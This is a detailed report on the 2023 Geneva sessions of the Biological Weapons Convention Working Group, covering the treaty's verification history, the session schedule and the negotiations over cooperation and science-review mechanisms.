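# The 2023 Sessions of the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group

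## Why the Working Group was created and what it was asked to do

The Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention is a diplomatic body open to every country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that outlaws biological weapons. Those countries, called "states parties", created it in December 2022 to find ways to strengthen the treaty, which has no system for checking whether its members comply. The Working Group met in Geneva three times in 2023, for two days in March to organize its work, then for two weeks in August and one week in December to discuss substantive issues.

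### What the Convention bans and what it lacks

The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Under Article I, they agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article I does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited. However, NTI, a US non-profit, notes that the 1996 Review Conference reaffirmed that use also violates the Convention.

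Five other articles came up repeatedly in 2023:

- Article IV obliges each state party to take the national measures, such as laws, that it needs to enforce the ban on its own territory.
- Article V commits states parties to consult one another when a problem arises.
- Article VI lets a state party ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach.
- Article VII commits the others to help a state party that a breach has exposed to danger.
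- Article X commits them to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and gives each a right to take part.

Article X is politically important because many developing countries expect access to the peaceful uses of biology in return for renouncing the weapons and accepting controls. In 2022 Russia invoked Articles V and VI over laboratories in Ukraine that had received US funding. A consultative meeting in September ended without consensus, and the Security Council later rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

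Unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no international organization that verifies compliance, according to *BWC Parties Prepare for Review Meeting* in Arms Control Today. Filippa Lentzos's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that each government has had to judge the others' compliance with its own resources. Many states parties send in yearly returns on relevant laboratories, activities and laws, known as "confidence-building measures", but nearly half send nothing. Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (CBW Events, 2022) reports that 95 of the 184 states parties had sent in returns by late November 2022, which was a record.

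Until 2022, the treaty's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, consisted of three UN officials. The Convention also had no standing source of scientific advice. The Review Conferences, which bring all states parties together about every five years, are supposed to take new science into account, but genome editing and related fields advance much faster than that schedule.

### Thirty years of argument about verification

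Compliance with the Convention is hard to verify because whether an agent is banned depends on its intended use. A state may keep dangerous agents for vaccines or protective research if the types and quantities fit that use. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow an agent for a weapon, so an inspector may find the same equipment whether the work is permitted or banned.

In September 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, the Third Review Conference asked a group of government experts whether technical means could overcome this problem. The group, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), held four sessions in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth of Hungary and examined 21 possible measures. Some work from a distance, such as satellite surveillance, scanning scientific publications, and declarations by governments about their own facilities.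 Others require access to a site, such as interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations, and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts assessed how much information each measure would yield, whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and how it would affect commercial secrets.

VEREX's *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying. Combinations looked more promising. The experts tried out five, one of which combined declarations and shared information with satellite surveillance and visual inspection, and found that measures sometimes achieved more together than they would have separately. But some weaknesses remained in every combination, and combining measures could make others worse. The Netherlands and Canada had jointly tried out an inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had done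 the same at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the visits had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Two trials by willing hosts are weak evidence, but they bore directly on the confidentiality objection that industry would press for the rest of the decade.

A Special Conference in 1994 considered the VEREX findings and created the Ad Hoc Group, again open to all states parties. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", and to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. This instrument was to be a protocol, an additional treaty attached to the Convention, and was to cover definitions, confidence-building, compliance measures and Article X. The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets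 marked the wording still in dispute. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, counted 1,222 opening and 1,221 closing brackets in the last version.

On 30 March 2001 Tóth, who also chaired this group, tried to resolve the dispute with a compromise draft, the "composite text", which was 210 pages long according to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*. Seven states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, responded in May by calling for a return to the rolling text. In July the United States rejected the compromise, and the talks collapsed. The United States argued that the protocol would be ineffective. It was also worried about exposing its biodefence work, and its drug and biotechnology companies feared for their trade secrets.

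In *Compliance and verification* (2023), a daily report from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), Guthrie disputed the belief, still held by many delegates, that a protocol was within reach in 2001 and that the United States alone prevented it. Most of the evidence supports Guthrie. The draft was a long way from agreement, with more than 1,200 pairs of brackets marking disputed text, and the seven states had themselves described wide differences on several issues. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks as diplomats, add that other major powers shared the American concerns to some extent. The United States did end the negotiations, though, and many non-aligned countries have seen resuming them as the natural remedy.

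For the next two decades, states parties talked but didn't decide much. Experts usually met in the middle of the year and a Meeting of States Parties followed towards the end of it, but states parties could not agree at the second meeting on conclusions from the first. Since even the choice of topics required consensus, opponents could keep verification off the agenda. In 2012, five Western-aligned states submitted a paper titled "We need to talk about compliance". States parties also reached no consensus on the results of the last cycle of meetings, from 2017 to 2020, and recorded their regret about this in the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022).

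The United States made the opening proposal. On 22 November 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, told a Meeting of States Parties that efforts to strengthen the treaty had been "treading water" for twenty years. In *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2021), she proposed some immediate steps, including a science review, and a new expert working group for the harder questions. The group would examine measures to improve implementation and transparency and to "enhance assurance of compliance". She did not use the word "verification". Three days earlier, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had urged delegations to drop "old all-or-nothing mindsets" (*Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021). Together, the two statements can fairly be read as an offer to discuss compliance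 without going back to the old protocol.

Guthrie, in BWPP's *The opening day of the 2020 Meeting of States Parties* (2021), saw a change in the US position but could not tell how far it would go. The change led several Western governments, which had kept quiet while they expected a US veto, to call openly for formal compliance measures at the Ninth Review Conference a year later. Canada and the Netherlands proposed a draft decision there to set up the expert group.

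### Consensus, regional groups and a group of one

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022 under Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy. Like the Working Group after it, the conference decided by consensus, so any one of the more than 180 states parties could block a decision that all the others wanted.

States parties divide the posts of chair and vice-chair among three regional groups: the Western Group, the Eastern European Group, and the Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States. On the opening day, Russia complained that one member of the Eastern European Group had blocked Russian candidates for conference posts. It left the group and declared a new regional group with Russia as its only member and the same status as the other three. Taken literally, the claim would entitle one country to as many turns in office as a group of dozens. The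 conference "noted" the decision and Russia's assurance that it set no precedent and applied only within the Convention, but continued to fill every post through the three existing groups. Russia also cut short a statement by NATO, an observer, which started a dispute that culminated in December 2023.

### The last week of the Ninth Review Conference

Late on Sunday 11 December, at the start of the final week, the diplomats Bencini had appointed to lead on particular topics circulated an ambitious draft package. It included a group of experts to strengthen the treaty, a body to promote cooperation under Article X and a scientific advisory process. Most delegations broadly supported the package, but it shrank over the next five days.

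| Draft | Group to strengthen the treaty | Cooperation under Article X | Scientific advice | New staff posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December | Group of Experts, 15 days a year | Steering Group | Scientific Advisory Process | 4 |
| 14 December | Group of Experts, 20 days a year | Steering Group | Scientific Advisory Board | 2 |
| 15 December | Working Group, 15 days a year | Cooperation Advisory Group | Scientific Advisory Group | 2 |
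| Adopted 16 December | Working Group, 15 days a year | A mechanism, still to be designed | A mechanism, still to be designed | 1 |

On the Wednesday, Iran rejected most of the package. It had done much the same in 2016, arguing that a busy programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable with having no binding treaty. This time it cited sanctions. Russia had refused on the Monday to let a committee forward its draft review of the Convention's articles. On the Friday, after a plenary had waited in silence for minutes to see if anyone would object, Russia rejected the review itself. Bencini dropped that part of the document.

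Bencini's working rule for amendments explains much of the shrinkage. Unopposed changes stayed in, but if anyone opposed a change, the text went back to wording from an earlier conference. There was no earlier wording for the two new bodies, so very little remained when delegations could not agree on their design. Late on the Thursday, the bargaining moved to a small room with few participants. Iran's and Russia's public refusals are on record, but there is no record, including in Guthrie's reports for CBW Events, of who cut which line about the two bodies.

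In *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023), Guthrie called the conference's outcome "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral". Delegates removed what they could not agree on and passed the largest questions to the new Working Group. *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, Lentzos's chapter on 2022 in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, quotes Bencini's view that the outcome was "as far as we could go".

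### The mandate

The decisions that survived are in Part II of the Final Document. Under paragraph 8, the Working Group must work out "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", which it then recommends to states parties. Supporters of a new treaty could live with that wording, and so could governments that preferred voluntary steps. The measures must also support cooperation, research and economic development. Paragraph 8 lists seven topics:

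- (a) international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- (b) scientific and technological developments that bear on the Convention
- (c) confidence-building and transparency
- (d) compliance and verification
- (e) national implementation
- (f) assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- (g) organizational, institutional and financial arrangements

Topic (d) put both "compliance" and "verification" on the agenda of the states parties' regular meetings for the first time since the protocol talks. Guthrie judged this perhaps the most significant step forward in the document. Under paragraph 9, the new mandate does not replace or change the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate, so a state that wants to resume the old negotiations can join the new ones without giving anything up.

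The Working Group was also given two tasks that are not on the list. Paragraph 18 records a decision "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to support cooperation and assistance under Article X, and paragraph 19 uses the same wording for a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise states parties. In both cases the Working Group must first make "appropriate recommendations". Neither paragraph indicates who would sit on these bodies, what powers they would have or who would pay for them. During the conference the Philippines suggested telling the new group to treat the two tasks as a priority, but the adopted text sets no order of work.

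The Working Group received 15 days a year for substantive meetings from 2023 to 2026 and was encouraged to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". When it finishes, paragraph 16 requires it to adopt a report with conclusions and recommendations by consensus, so a single objection can hold up the report. The Working Group cannot put anything into effect by itself. Its report goes to the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027 at the latest, or to an earlier Special Conference if states parties request one.

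In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie asked whether the disagreements that had stripped the two mechanisms of content in December 2022 would reappear in the Working Group, where the same states would decide by the same rule. The target date, at least, proved too optimistic. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Working Group ended its penultimate session in August 2026 with its report still in draft.

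The record of the 2023 sessions consists of the Working Group's procedural reports, states' working papers, and Guthrie's daily reports. The procedural reports list what happened but contain no position on substance. Guthrie's reports, which began with BWPP's *The BWC Working Group* (2023) on the morning of the first meeting, supply most of the detail about who argued what, but they are one observer's account.

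## The March 2023 session and the appointment of topic leaders

The Working Group first met at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 15 and 16 March 2023. BWPP noted on the eve of the session that the Review Conference had given the meeting only one specific task, electing a chair and two vice-chairs to serve until the end of 2024. Delegates had to decide how to divide the Working Group's time and what it should produce. These questions matter a great deal under the consensus rule, since opponents of a topic can try to keep it off the timetable.

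### Electing the officers

The non-aligned group nominated Ambassador Flávio Damico of Brazil as chair. The Western Group nominated Ambassador Camille Petit of France as one vice-chair, and the Eastern European Group nominated Irakli Jgenti, Georgia's deputy permanent representative to the UN in Geneva, as the other vice-chair.

Richard Guthrie's *The first day of the BWC Working Group organizational meeting* (BWPP, 2023) describes the elections. Delegates elected Damico by acclamation, but he was also chairing the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons until May, so Petit presided over the rest of the session.

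Russia delayed the third appointment by only a day. When Damico put the vice-chairs to the meeting, Russia asked for more time to consider Jgenti, and the meeting agreed. Guthrie gives no reason for the request, though less than four months earlier Russia had left the group that nominated Jgenti. Delegates approved Jgenti first thing on Thursday.

The BWC Working Group's *Procedural report of the first session of the Working Group* (2023) lists delegations from 82 of the 185 states that were then parties to the Convention. Egypt and Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, took part without a say in decisions. Comoros, Israel, the European Union and the World Health Organization attended as observers. Fewer than half of the states parties therefore helped set a timetable that ran to the end of 2026.

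### One agenda for four years

Shortly before the meeting, Damico and Petit circulated a draft agenda that dealt mainly with organizational business. Delegations immediately disagreed about whether the two-day meeting needed its own agenda, separate from one for the Working Group as a whole.

Russia proposed a different text based on the agenda of the 1990s Ad Hoc Group. The 1995 agenda included an item on adopting rules of procedure, which the Ad Hoc Group had needed, but the Review Conference had already specified the Working Group's rules. Delegates still used the Russian text as a starting point and began to develop an agenda that could serve for the Working Group's whole life.

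Delegations then had to decide how detailed the agenda should be. Some wanted a simple one, because the work might continue into 2026 and nobody could foresee what it would require. Others feared that too much flexibility would lead to long procedural arguments at later meetings over how to tackle particular issues.

The agenda they adopted on Thursday has eight items. Seven are routine: opening the session, electing officers, adopting the agenda, confirming the rules, organizational matters, "other matters" and the report. Only item 6 is substantive, and it repeats the mandate's general wording on measures without naming any of the seven topics. Supporters of a simple agenda thus got most of what they wanted, and the detail went into a separate schedule, which is only "indicative".

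Agreeing on one agenda for all the Working Group's sessions was useful. Lentzos points out that the August and December sessions ran under the agenda and rules confirmed in March. By contrast, the Meeting of States Parties that December had to agree on its rules again, which gave Russia a chance to block it.

### Dividing up sixty days

On Wednesday most delegations were content to keep the seven topics as the Review Conference had listed them. Several thought that cooperation, science and verification might need more time than the others. One suggestion was to group the topics in blocks, so that the August session would cover one topic in its first week and another in its second.

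Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the Review Conference, proposed working through all the topics in the first two years. The Working Group could then take stock, go through them again in 2025 and, if necessary, once more in 2026. Several delegations liked this. He called these rounds "cycles", which reminded some of the repetitive expert meetings of earlier years. But there was a practical reason to return to each topic: diplomats need time to send a new proposal home and receive instructions, so a single discussion seldom gets further than first reactions.

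A draft schedule went out on Wednesday night, but a technical problem kept many delegations from seeing it until the morning. According to BWPP's *Completion of the First Session of the Working Group on organizational issues* (2023), delegates began Thursday's debate by discussing whether the Working Group had seven topics or nine. There were nine if the cooperation mechanism and the science review mechanism counted as separate topics. Delegates agreed to set aside time for each mechanism.

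Delegations found it harder to agree on how much time each topic should get. Some argued that compliance and verification deserved more days than cooperation or science, which experts had discussed far more in recent years. Others opposed giving any topic extra time at the others' expense. Guthrie does not identify the countries on either side. The bargaining moved between the plenary and informal consultations, and the session ran into the evening, after the interpreters had left.

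The procedural report assigns the days as follows. The figures for cooperation and science each include two days on the proposed mechanisms, one in 2023 and one in 2024.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation under Article X | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Science and technology | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Compliance and verification | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
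| Assistance under Article VII | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Confidence-building and transparency | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| National implementation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Organization and finance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All topics together | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Preparing the final report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **15** | **15** | **15** | **60** |

Cooperation, science and verification each have ten days. If the mechanism days are left out, verification leads by ten days to eight. Both sides could therefore claim to have got what they wanted, which is probably why the days were divided this way.

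The schedule also broadly followed Bencini's idea. Article VII was the only topic given no time in 2023, but it received the first four meeting days of 2024. After those four days, the Working Group would have discussed every topic once and could start returning to earlier ones.

The schedule did little to help the Working Group meet the target of finishing before the end of 2025. The group would prepare its report by then only "if the Working Group decides so by consensus"; otherwise, it would do so in the second session of 2026. The five days set aside for preparing the report were also all in 2026.

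Guthrie was surprised that delegates had planned so far ahead, since schedules of this length rarely survive intact. He also saw a risk that negotiators who did not want progress could use the well-known tactic of insisting on the agreed programme when most delegations would prefer to change it, and that the consultations needed to amend the schedule could take up time. But the dates proved fairly easy to move. CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024) records that states parties amended the schedule later in 2023, and they did so again in later years. The practice of assigning topics to particular days lasted longer, and CBW Events expected the seventh session, in December 2025, to be the first substantive session to depart from it.

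The first week of the August session coincided with a preparatory meeting for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in Vienna, and countries with small disarmament delegations could struggle to cover both. That week was set aside for cooperation under Article X, the topic in which many developing countries had the most at stake.

Delegates also discussed whether to write progress reports. They settled on procedural reports, and even these need consensus. Nobody discussed what form the final report might take.

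### Building blocks for a later treaty

On Wednesday afternoon, the US ambassador, Ken Ward, noted that the Working Group's aims included legally binding measures and efforts to "institutionalise" the Convention. In the US view, the group should therefore identify, by the end of its sixty days, "building blocks" for a subsequent formal negotiation, which could "finally achieve an implementation agreement for the BWC".

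Guthrie remarked that for much of the previous two decades the United States would not have brought this view to a meeting on the Convention. It was a real change for the government that had ended the protocol talks in 2001. But the commitment was limited, because an "implementation agreement" could contain much less verification than the old protocol, and the negotiation would come later, in another body.

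The written version that followed in December, the United States' *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023), was more cautious. It describes a framework of measures as a basis for further action, "including the possible negotiation of a supplementary agreement". A year later, the United States and ten co-sponsors, including Germany and the United Kingdom, submitted a more detailed paper on what a permanent body might look like, *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization* (2024). By August 2026, the United States was raising questions about the term "legally-binding" in the verification passages of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

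Outside the formal meetings in March 2023, many delegates told Guthrie that they agreed with preparing building blocks for a legally binding instrument. Others thought the Working Group should identify parts of a collection of measures and forward them to a new body for development. Guthrie concluded that delegates had no agreed vision of how the substantive work would proceed.

On 1 August, BWPP's *Setting the scene for the substantive sessions of the BWC Working Group* (2023) still treated the level of detail needed as an open question. The Working Group could outline a set of measures and leave a later process to elaborate them, or it could propose detailed measures itself. An outline is easier and quicker to agree on than a detailed text because it postpones the hard bargaining.

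In practice, the answer depended on the topic. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a draft decision with a separate annex for each of the two mechanisms, and delegates arguing over details such as who may set up a temporary scientific panel. On verification, however, delegates broadly agreed that the next Review Conference should create another open-ended working group.

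### The Friends of the Chair

In March Bencini told delegates how useful the topic leaders had been at the Review Conference. There was broad support for appointing topic leaders in the Working Group too, mainly because they could make progress between formal sessions, which was very important with only 15 meeting days a year.

After the March session, Damico and the two vice-chairs, known together as the Bureau, made the appointments. Delegates first called the appointees "facilitators" and then, increasingly, "Friends of the Chair". BWPP published this list on 1 August:

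| Topic | Friends of the Chair |
|---|---|
| Cooperation under Article X | JJ Domingo (Philippines); Thomas Fetz and Trevor Smith (Canada) |
| Science and technology | Grisselle Rodríguez (Panama); Peter Ahabwe and Musa Kwehangana (Uganda); Vincent Bodson (Belgium); Ljupčo Gjorgjinski (North Macedonia) |
| Confidence-building and transparency | Angel Horna (Peru); Laurent Masmejean (Switzerland) |
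| Compliance and verification | Alonso Martínez (Mexico); Robert Bosch (Netherlands) |
| National implementation | Grisselle Rodríguez (Panama); Athikarn Dilogwathana (Thailand); Reski Ilahi (Indonesia); Faith Bagamuhunda (Uganda); Michelle Carr (Australia) |
| Assistance under Article VII | Angel Dalmazzo (Argentina); Sofie Kallehauge (Denmark) |
| Organization and finance | Husham Ahmed (Pakistan); Ichiro Ogasawara and Shigeru Umetsu (Japan); Arsen Omarov (Kazakhstan) |

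The list contains 22 people from 18 countries. Where only two countries share a topic, one is Western and the other is in Latin America or Asia. Canada and the Netherlands, which had proposed the expert group in 2022, took on two of the most contested topics. None of the Friends came from the United States, Russia, China or Iran, although a consensus would have to include all four.

A Friend of the Chair introduces the topic, consults delegations, looks for positions that overlap and reports back, but has no power to make decisions. BWPP's *A possible mechanism for international cooperation and assistance/Article X* (2023) gives an example from 10 August. The plenary paused in the morning for about an hour of informal consultations, and late in the afternoon Domingo and Smith described where they thought delegations might agree. Delegations supported parts of what they heard, but none endorsed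 all of it.

The Friends influenced the process mostly through drafting. At the sixth session, in 2025, delegates received a "rolling text" based on the Friends' work, and the draft final report developed from it.

The March session did not settle the status of the Friends' own papers. The Ad Hoc Group had allowed its Friends to issue working papers in their own right, partly because most governments have strict rules about putting their country's name on a document. The Working Group had no such practice, and by the fourth day of the August session delegates were debating how to circulate the Friends' first paper.

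## The August 2023 session on cooperation, science review and national implementation

The Working Group's second session, from 7 to 18 August 2023, was its first to discuss substantive issues. Delegates followed the March timetable, discussing cooperation first, then science and technology, then national implementation. UNODA (2023), the UN's disarmament office, lists 27 working papers for the session, about 20 of them on cooperation or science.

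The session ended without any recommendations, but it produced the outline that both mechanisms have kept since: a large body open to every state party and a small one to do most of the work.

### The quarrel over Article X

Much of the equipment that states parties undertake to exchange under Article X could also serve a weapons programme. Some governments hold that economic sanctions and refusals to license exports for peaceful use are contrary to the article. According to BWPP's *International cooperation and assistance/Article X* (2023), a larger number disagree and stress how hard it is to control dual-use goods. Exporting countries also want to make the final decision on what they sell.

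Earlier attempts to do more about Article X produced little. Negotiators of the failed protocol had drafted provisions for a "cooperation committee". In 2006 states parties could not agree on an action plan, and from 2009 the non-aligned group repeatedly proposed a mechanism. The 2011 Review Conference set up a database for requesting and offering help, which several delegations consider underused. India suggested a voluntary trust fund in 2019.

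By August 2023 delegations agreed more than they had in the past, at least about practical matters. BWPP's *Discussions on international cooperation and assistance measures* (2023) reports that there was broad support for some kind of new fund and that many countries gave similar accounts of fighting infectious disease with too little money and expertise. One speaker described diagnostic laboratories that were designed for rich countries and did not suit conditions in the poor ones where they were built. Delegations still disagreed about how large a part the Convention should play, and especially about whether it should have a procedure for settling disputes. Exporters have long resisted such a procedure because importing countries could presumably use it to challenge a refused export licence.

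### Designs for a cooperation mechanism

In working paper WP.1, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) proposed a "Cooperation Advisory Group", a name that the Review Conference had dropped from its draft.

Australia, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States focused on funding, proposing in WP.3 a voluntary trust fund governed by a fund committee. Because the fund would be voluntary, each donor could decide how much to give. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Latvia and Romania later added their names to the proposal.

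In WP.13, Pakistan proposed a compromise that it called "voluntary but assessed contributions". Assessed contributions are the shares of the Convention's costs that states parties must pay. Pakistan's phrase apparently means that each country would have a target but no duty to meet it, which would make the fund's income easier to predict. When Pakistan raised the idea again in 2025, some delegations worried that donors would treat the targets as upper limits.

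Iran's WP.21 called for a "Cooperation Committee", the name used in the protocol talks. Iran argued in a separate paper, WP.11, and again in 2024, that the mechanism should also deal with sanctions and refused export licences. This was the main difference between the designs. ASEAN's group and the Western fund could probably have been combined in one institution, but the Western sponsors had no reason to pay for a body that would examine their own export decisions.

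BWPP gives the elements of the compromise that the Friends of the Chair for cooperation outlined on 10 August:

- a committee open to all states parties
- a steering group of 15 members, deciding by consensus, with seats allocated through the Convention's regional groups but reflecting geography
- assessed contributions to pay for the steering group and for extra staff in the Implementation Support Unit
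- a project fund, with money from states parties and other donors, to which any state party could apply
- a "results-oriented" action plan to guide the choice of projects, based on gaps and needs that states parties identify in improved national reports on Article X

The steering group would also help match donors with countries seeking assistance, partly through the existing database. Georgia, Malawi, Norway and the Philippines had submitted their own paper on an action plan, WP.22. Guthrie's account of the sketch does not mention sanctions, export licences or dispute settlement, so the Friends seem to have sought agreement by leaving out the issues that had been disputed longest.

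The sketch's division of the costs was sensible. Delegates feared that a purely voluntary fund would attract almost no donations. Guthrie adds that a foreign ministry can find it harder to get money from its finance ministry for a voluntary donation than for an assessed payment. Regular budget money is steadier, but states parties have a long history of late-night arguments over the Convention's budget. Under the sketch, the steering group and its staff would have a secure income, though the projects would still depend on donors.

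Several international organizations had sent speakers to explain how they managed and financed assistance, and those who named their main funders gave very similar lists. A new fund under the Convention might therefore just redirect money that the same governments were already spending elsewhere, a bigger problem that the session did not discuss. Guthrie later suggested judging any mechanism by whether it attracts additional funding, which seems the right test, but nothing in the 2023 designs ensured that it would.

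Supporters of a small group did not much mind its exact size but disagreed about how to choose its members. Some wanted to use the UN's five geographical groups, because Africa's needs differ from those of Latin America and the Caribbean. Others preferred the Convention's three groups, which date from the Cold War. The Friends tried to satisfy both camps with wording that left the method open. That wording also left open what Russia, by then a self-declared group of one, could claim. Under the consensus rule, any of the 15 members could block a project.

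Delegates also asked what was left for the Convention to do, since the World Health Organization, Interpol and many others already run related programmes. Damico suggested that other bodies may have moved into this area because the Convention had no institution to do the work. One suggestion was to limit the mechanism strictly to Article X, but others pointed out that the same laboratories and training also help a country respond to an attack under Article VII. An action plan based on reported gaps could reduce the overlap. However, delegates had not worked out what successful implementation of Article X would look like, so they had no agreed way to decide which gaps mattered.

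### Who should review the science

For years, proposals for a science review had followed one of two models, which BWPP's *Review of scientific and technological developments* (2023) calls "selected" and "open". A selected board has a limited number of experts and can study a new question quickly and in depth, as the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but it probably needs central funding. An open body admits experts from every state party that wants to send them. It includes more countries and has closer links to national governments, and participants would probably cover their own costs.

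More recent proposals combined the two in a hybrid, an open body that gives some tasks to smaller panels. On 16 August, a considerable majority of the speakers who stated a preference chose the hybrid, according to BWPP's *Discussions on the possible S&T developments review mechanism* (2023). Delegates referred most often to three papers: the United Kingdom's list of important elements for a review process (WP.9), Russia's proposal for a Scientific Advisory Committee (WP.16) and Iran's paper on a review mechanism (WP.19).

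Many delegates wanted to build on a text that North Macedonia submitted at the close of the 2022 Review Conference. The Friends of the Chair for science, one of whom came from North Macedonia, drew on this text for the informal paper they circulated on 15 August.

Delegates agreed on a hybrid but left most of its design open. They accepted that the experts should act independently of their governments and that a panel should balance scientific disciplines, gender and geography, but they had no procedure for choosing one. Differences over scope seemed to come mainly from a wish to avoid repeating other bodies' work. One suggestion was to survey the science generally before turning to single topics, though this could take time.

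The choice of topics was more political. An open body could set its own agenda, since every state party would have a seat, but some delegations wanted the Meeting of States Parties or the Review Conference to set it. The same disagreement affected oversight. Some states parties insist that only a Review Conference can take decisions under the Convention. If they are right, a panel that spots a new risk a year after one conference might wait four more years for instructions. Delegates wanted the mechanism to be both inclusive and quick, but these aims conflict here.

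Delegates spent less time on what the mechanism should produce. In informal conversations, many said they wanted advice that led to practical action, but there was no common view of how to achieve this. Funding was a smaller problem than for cooperation, because a science review has mainly administrative costs and no projects to fund. But if members of a small panel had to cover their own expenses, richer countries would find it easier to take part.

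The three days on wider scientific developments produced less argument, with long pauses because delegations had more time than they wanted to use. Apart from the mechanism, speakers concentrated on codes of conduct for scientists and often cited the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for such codes. Three years later, the United States wanted to delete the guidelines from the draft report, while China would accept no wording weaker than "acknowledge".

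Delegates also noted that once-expensive techniques had become cheap and were spreading to more industries. BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023) records that artificial intelligence was the advance from outside the life sciences they cited most often. They thought it could help find new medicines and detect outbreaks earlier, but could also make it cheaper to develop more dangerous pathogens. They used it mainly to illustrate why a review must work out what developments mean as well as identify them. The subject had become more pressing by August 2026, when the chair opened a session by mentioning recent reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses.

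### Why the two mechanisms had to move together

A science review and a cooperation fund would each be useful alone, and they are linked because of the history of bargaining under the Convention rather than any practical need. Science review appeals to both Western and developing countries because it can identify benefits as well as threats, but a cooperation mechanism matters most to developing countries. If states parties adopted the science review first, developing countries would lose some of their leverage in negotiating the cooperation mechanism.

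BWPP concluded in August 2023 that it was hard to imagine either the cooperation mechanism or the science review mechanism without the other. Later drafting supports this, as delegates were still reordering paragraphs in August 2026 to make the two decisions mirror each other. Because of this link, the science review, which soon became the more developed mechanism, had to wait for the cooperation mechanism.

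### National implementation and the standing of the Friends' papers

The last two days, 17 and 18 August, covered national implementation, the least divisive of the three subjects. Officials from South Africa, China, Uganda and Laos described their countries' experience. Delegations agreed that the Convention depends on what governments do at home, and that passing a law against biological weapons is much easier than building a system that prevents people from making them. Such a system requires policy, legislation, regulation and coordination between ministries, all regularly reviewed. Many states parties had not named a national contact point. No central agency existed to help them, and the Implementation Support Unit relied on voluntary contributions for much of its limited resources. The Friends for this topic promised an informal paper.

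The longest argument over the session's report concerned the conference room papers (CRPs) the Friends had already written, CRP.2 on the cooperation mechanism and CRP.5 on the science review. When delegates first asked for the cooperation paper, one suggestion was to attach it to the procedural report. Others objected that anything beyond plain facts in that report could lead to long discussions. Damico noted that delegations would want to be sure a Friends' paper did not have the same status as a government's working paper.

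Circulating the two texts as conference room papers only postponed the problem. BWPP's *National implementation discussions and adoption of the WG2 report* (2023) describes the debate on the final day. One view was that such papers exist only within the conference room, so the report need not mention them. Others wanted to preserve them as a basis for further work, and someone asked why the Friends had put so much effort into papers with no status. The dispute mattered because conference room papers tend to disappear from the record, while diplomats change posts every few years and their successors need to know what has already been tried.

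The compromise was a paragraph listing both papers in an annex, which kept them on the record. The paragraph describes them as "without prejudice to the positions of delegations" and adds that they do not imply agreement on their scope or content.

### What became of the two mechanisms

The Friends kept working between sessions. By August 2024 their cooperation paper included draft terms of reference for a steering group and a fund for voluntary donations, and the science text was more developed. Leonardo Bencini called for an "early harvest", in which a Special Conference in 2025 would adopt both mechanisms without waiting for the Working Group's other topics.

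Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who had succeeded Damico as chair, turned this idea into a draft decision. CBW Events' *Chair's proposal introduced in plenary and discussion of the ICA mechanism* (2024) reports that most speakers on 9 December supported the cooperation mechanism, and many of them wanted to adopt it promptly. Some objected to details of the draft, which asked countries receiving a project to pay part of its cost and added extra steps for any country three or more years behind on its contributions to the Convention. Both provisions could shut out the poorest applicants. Delegations also wanted a fair way to fill the steering group. Iran went further, saying of the whole mandate that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed."

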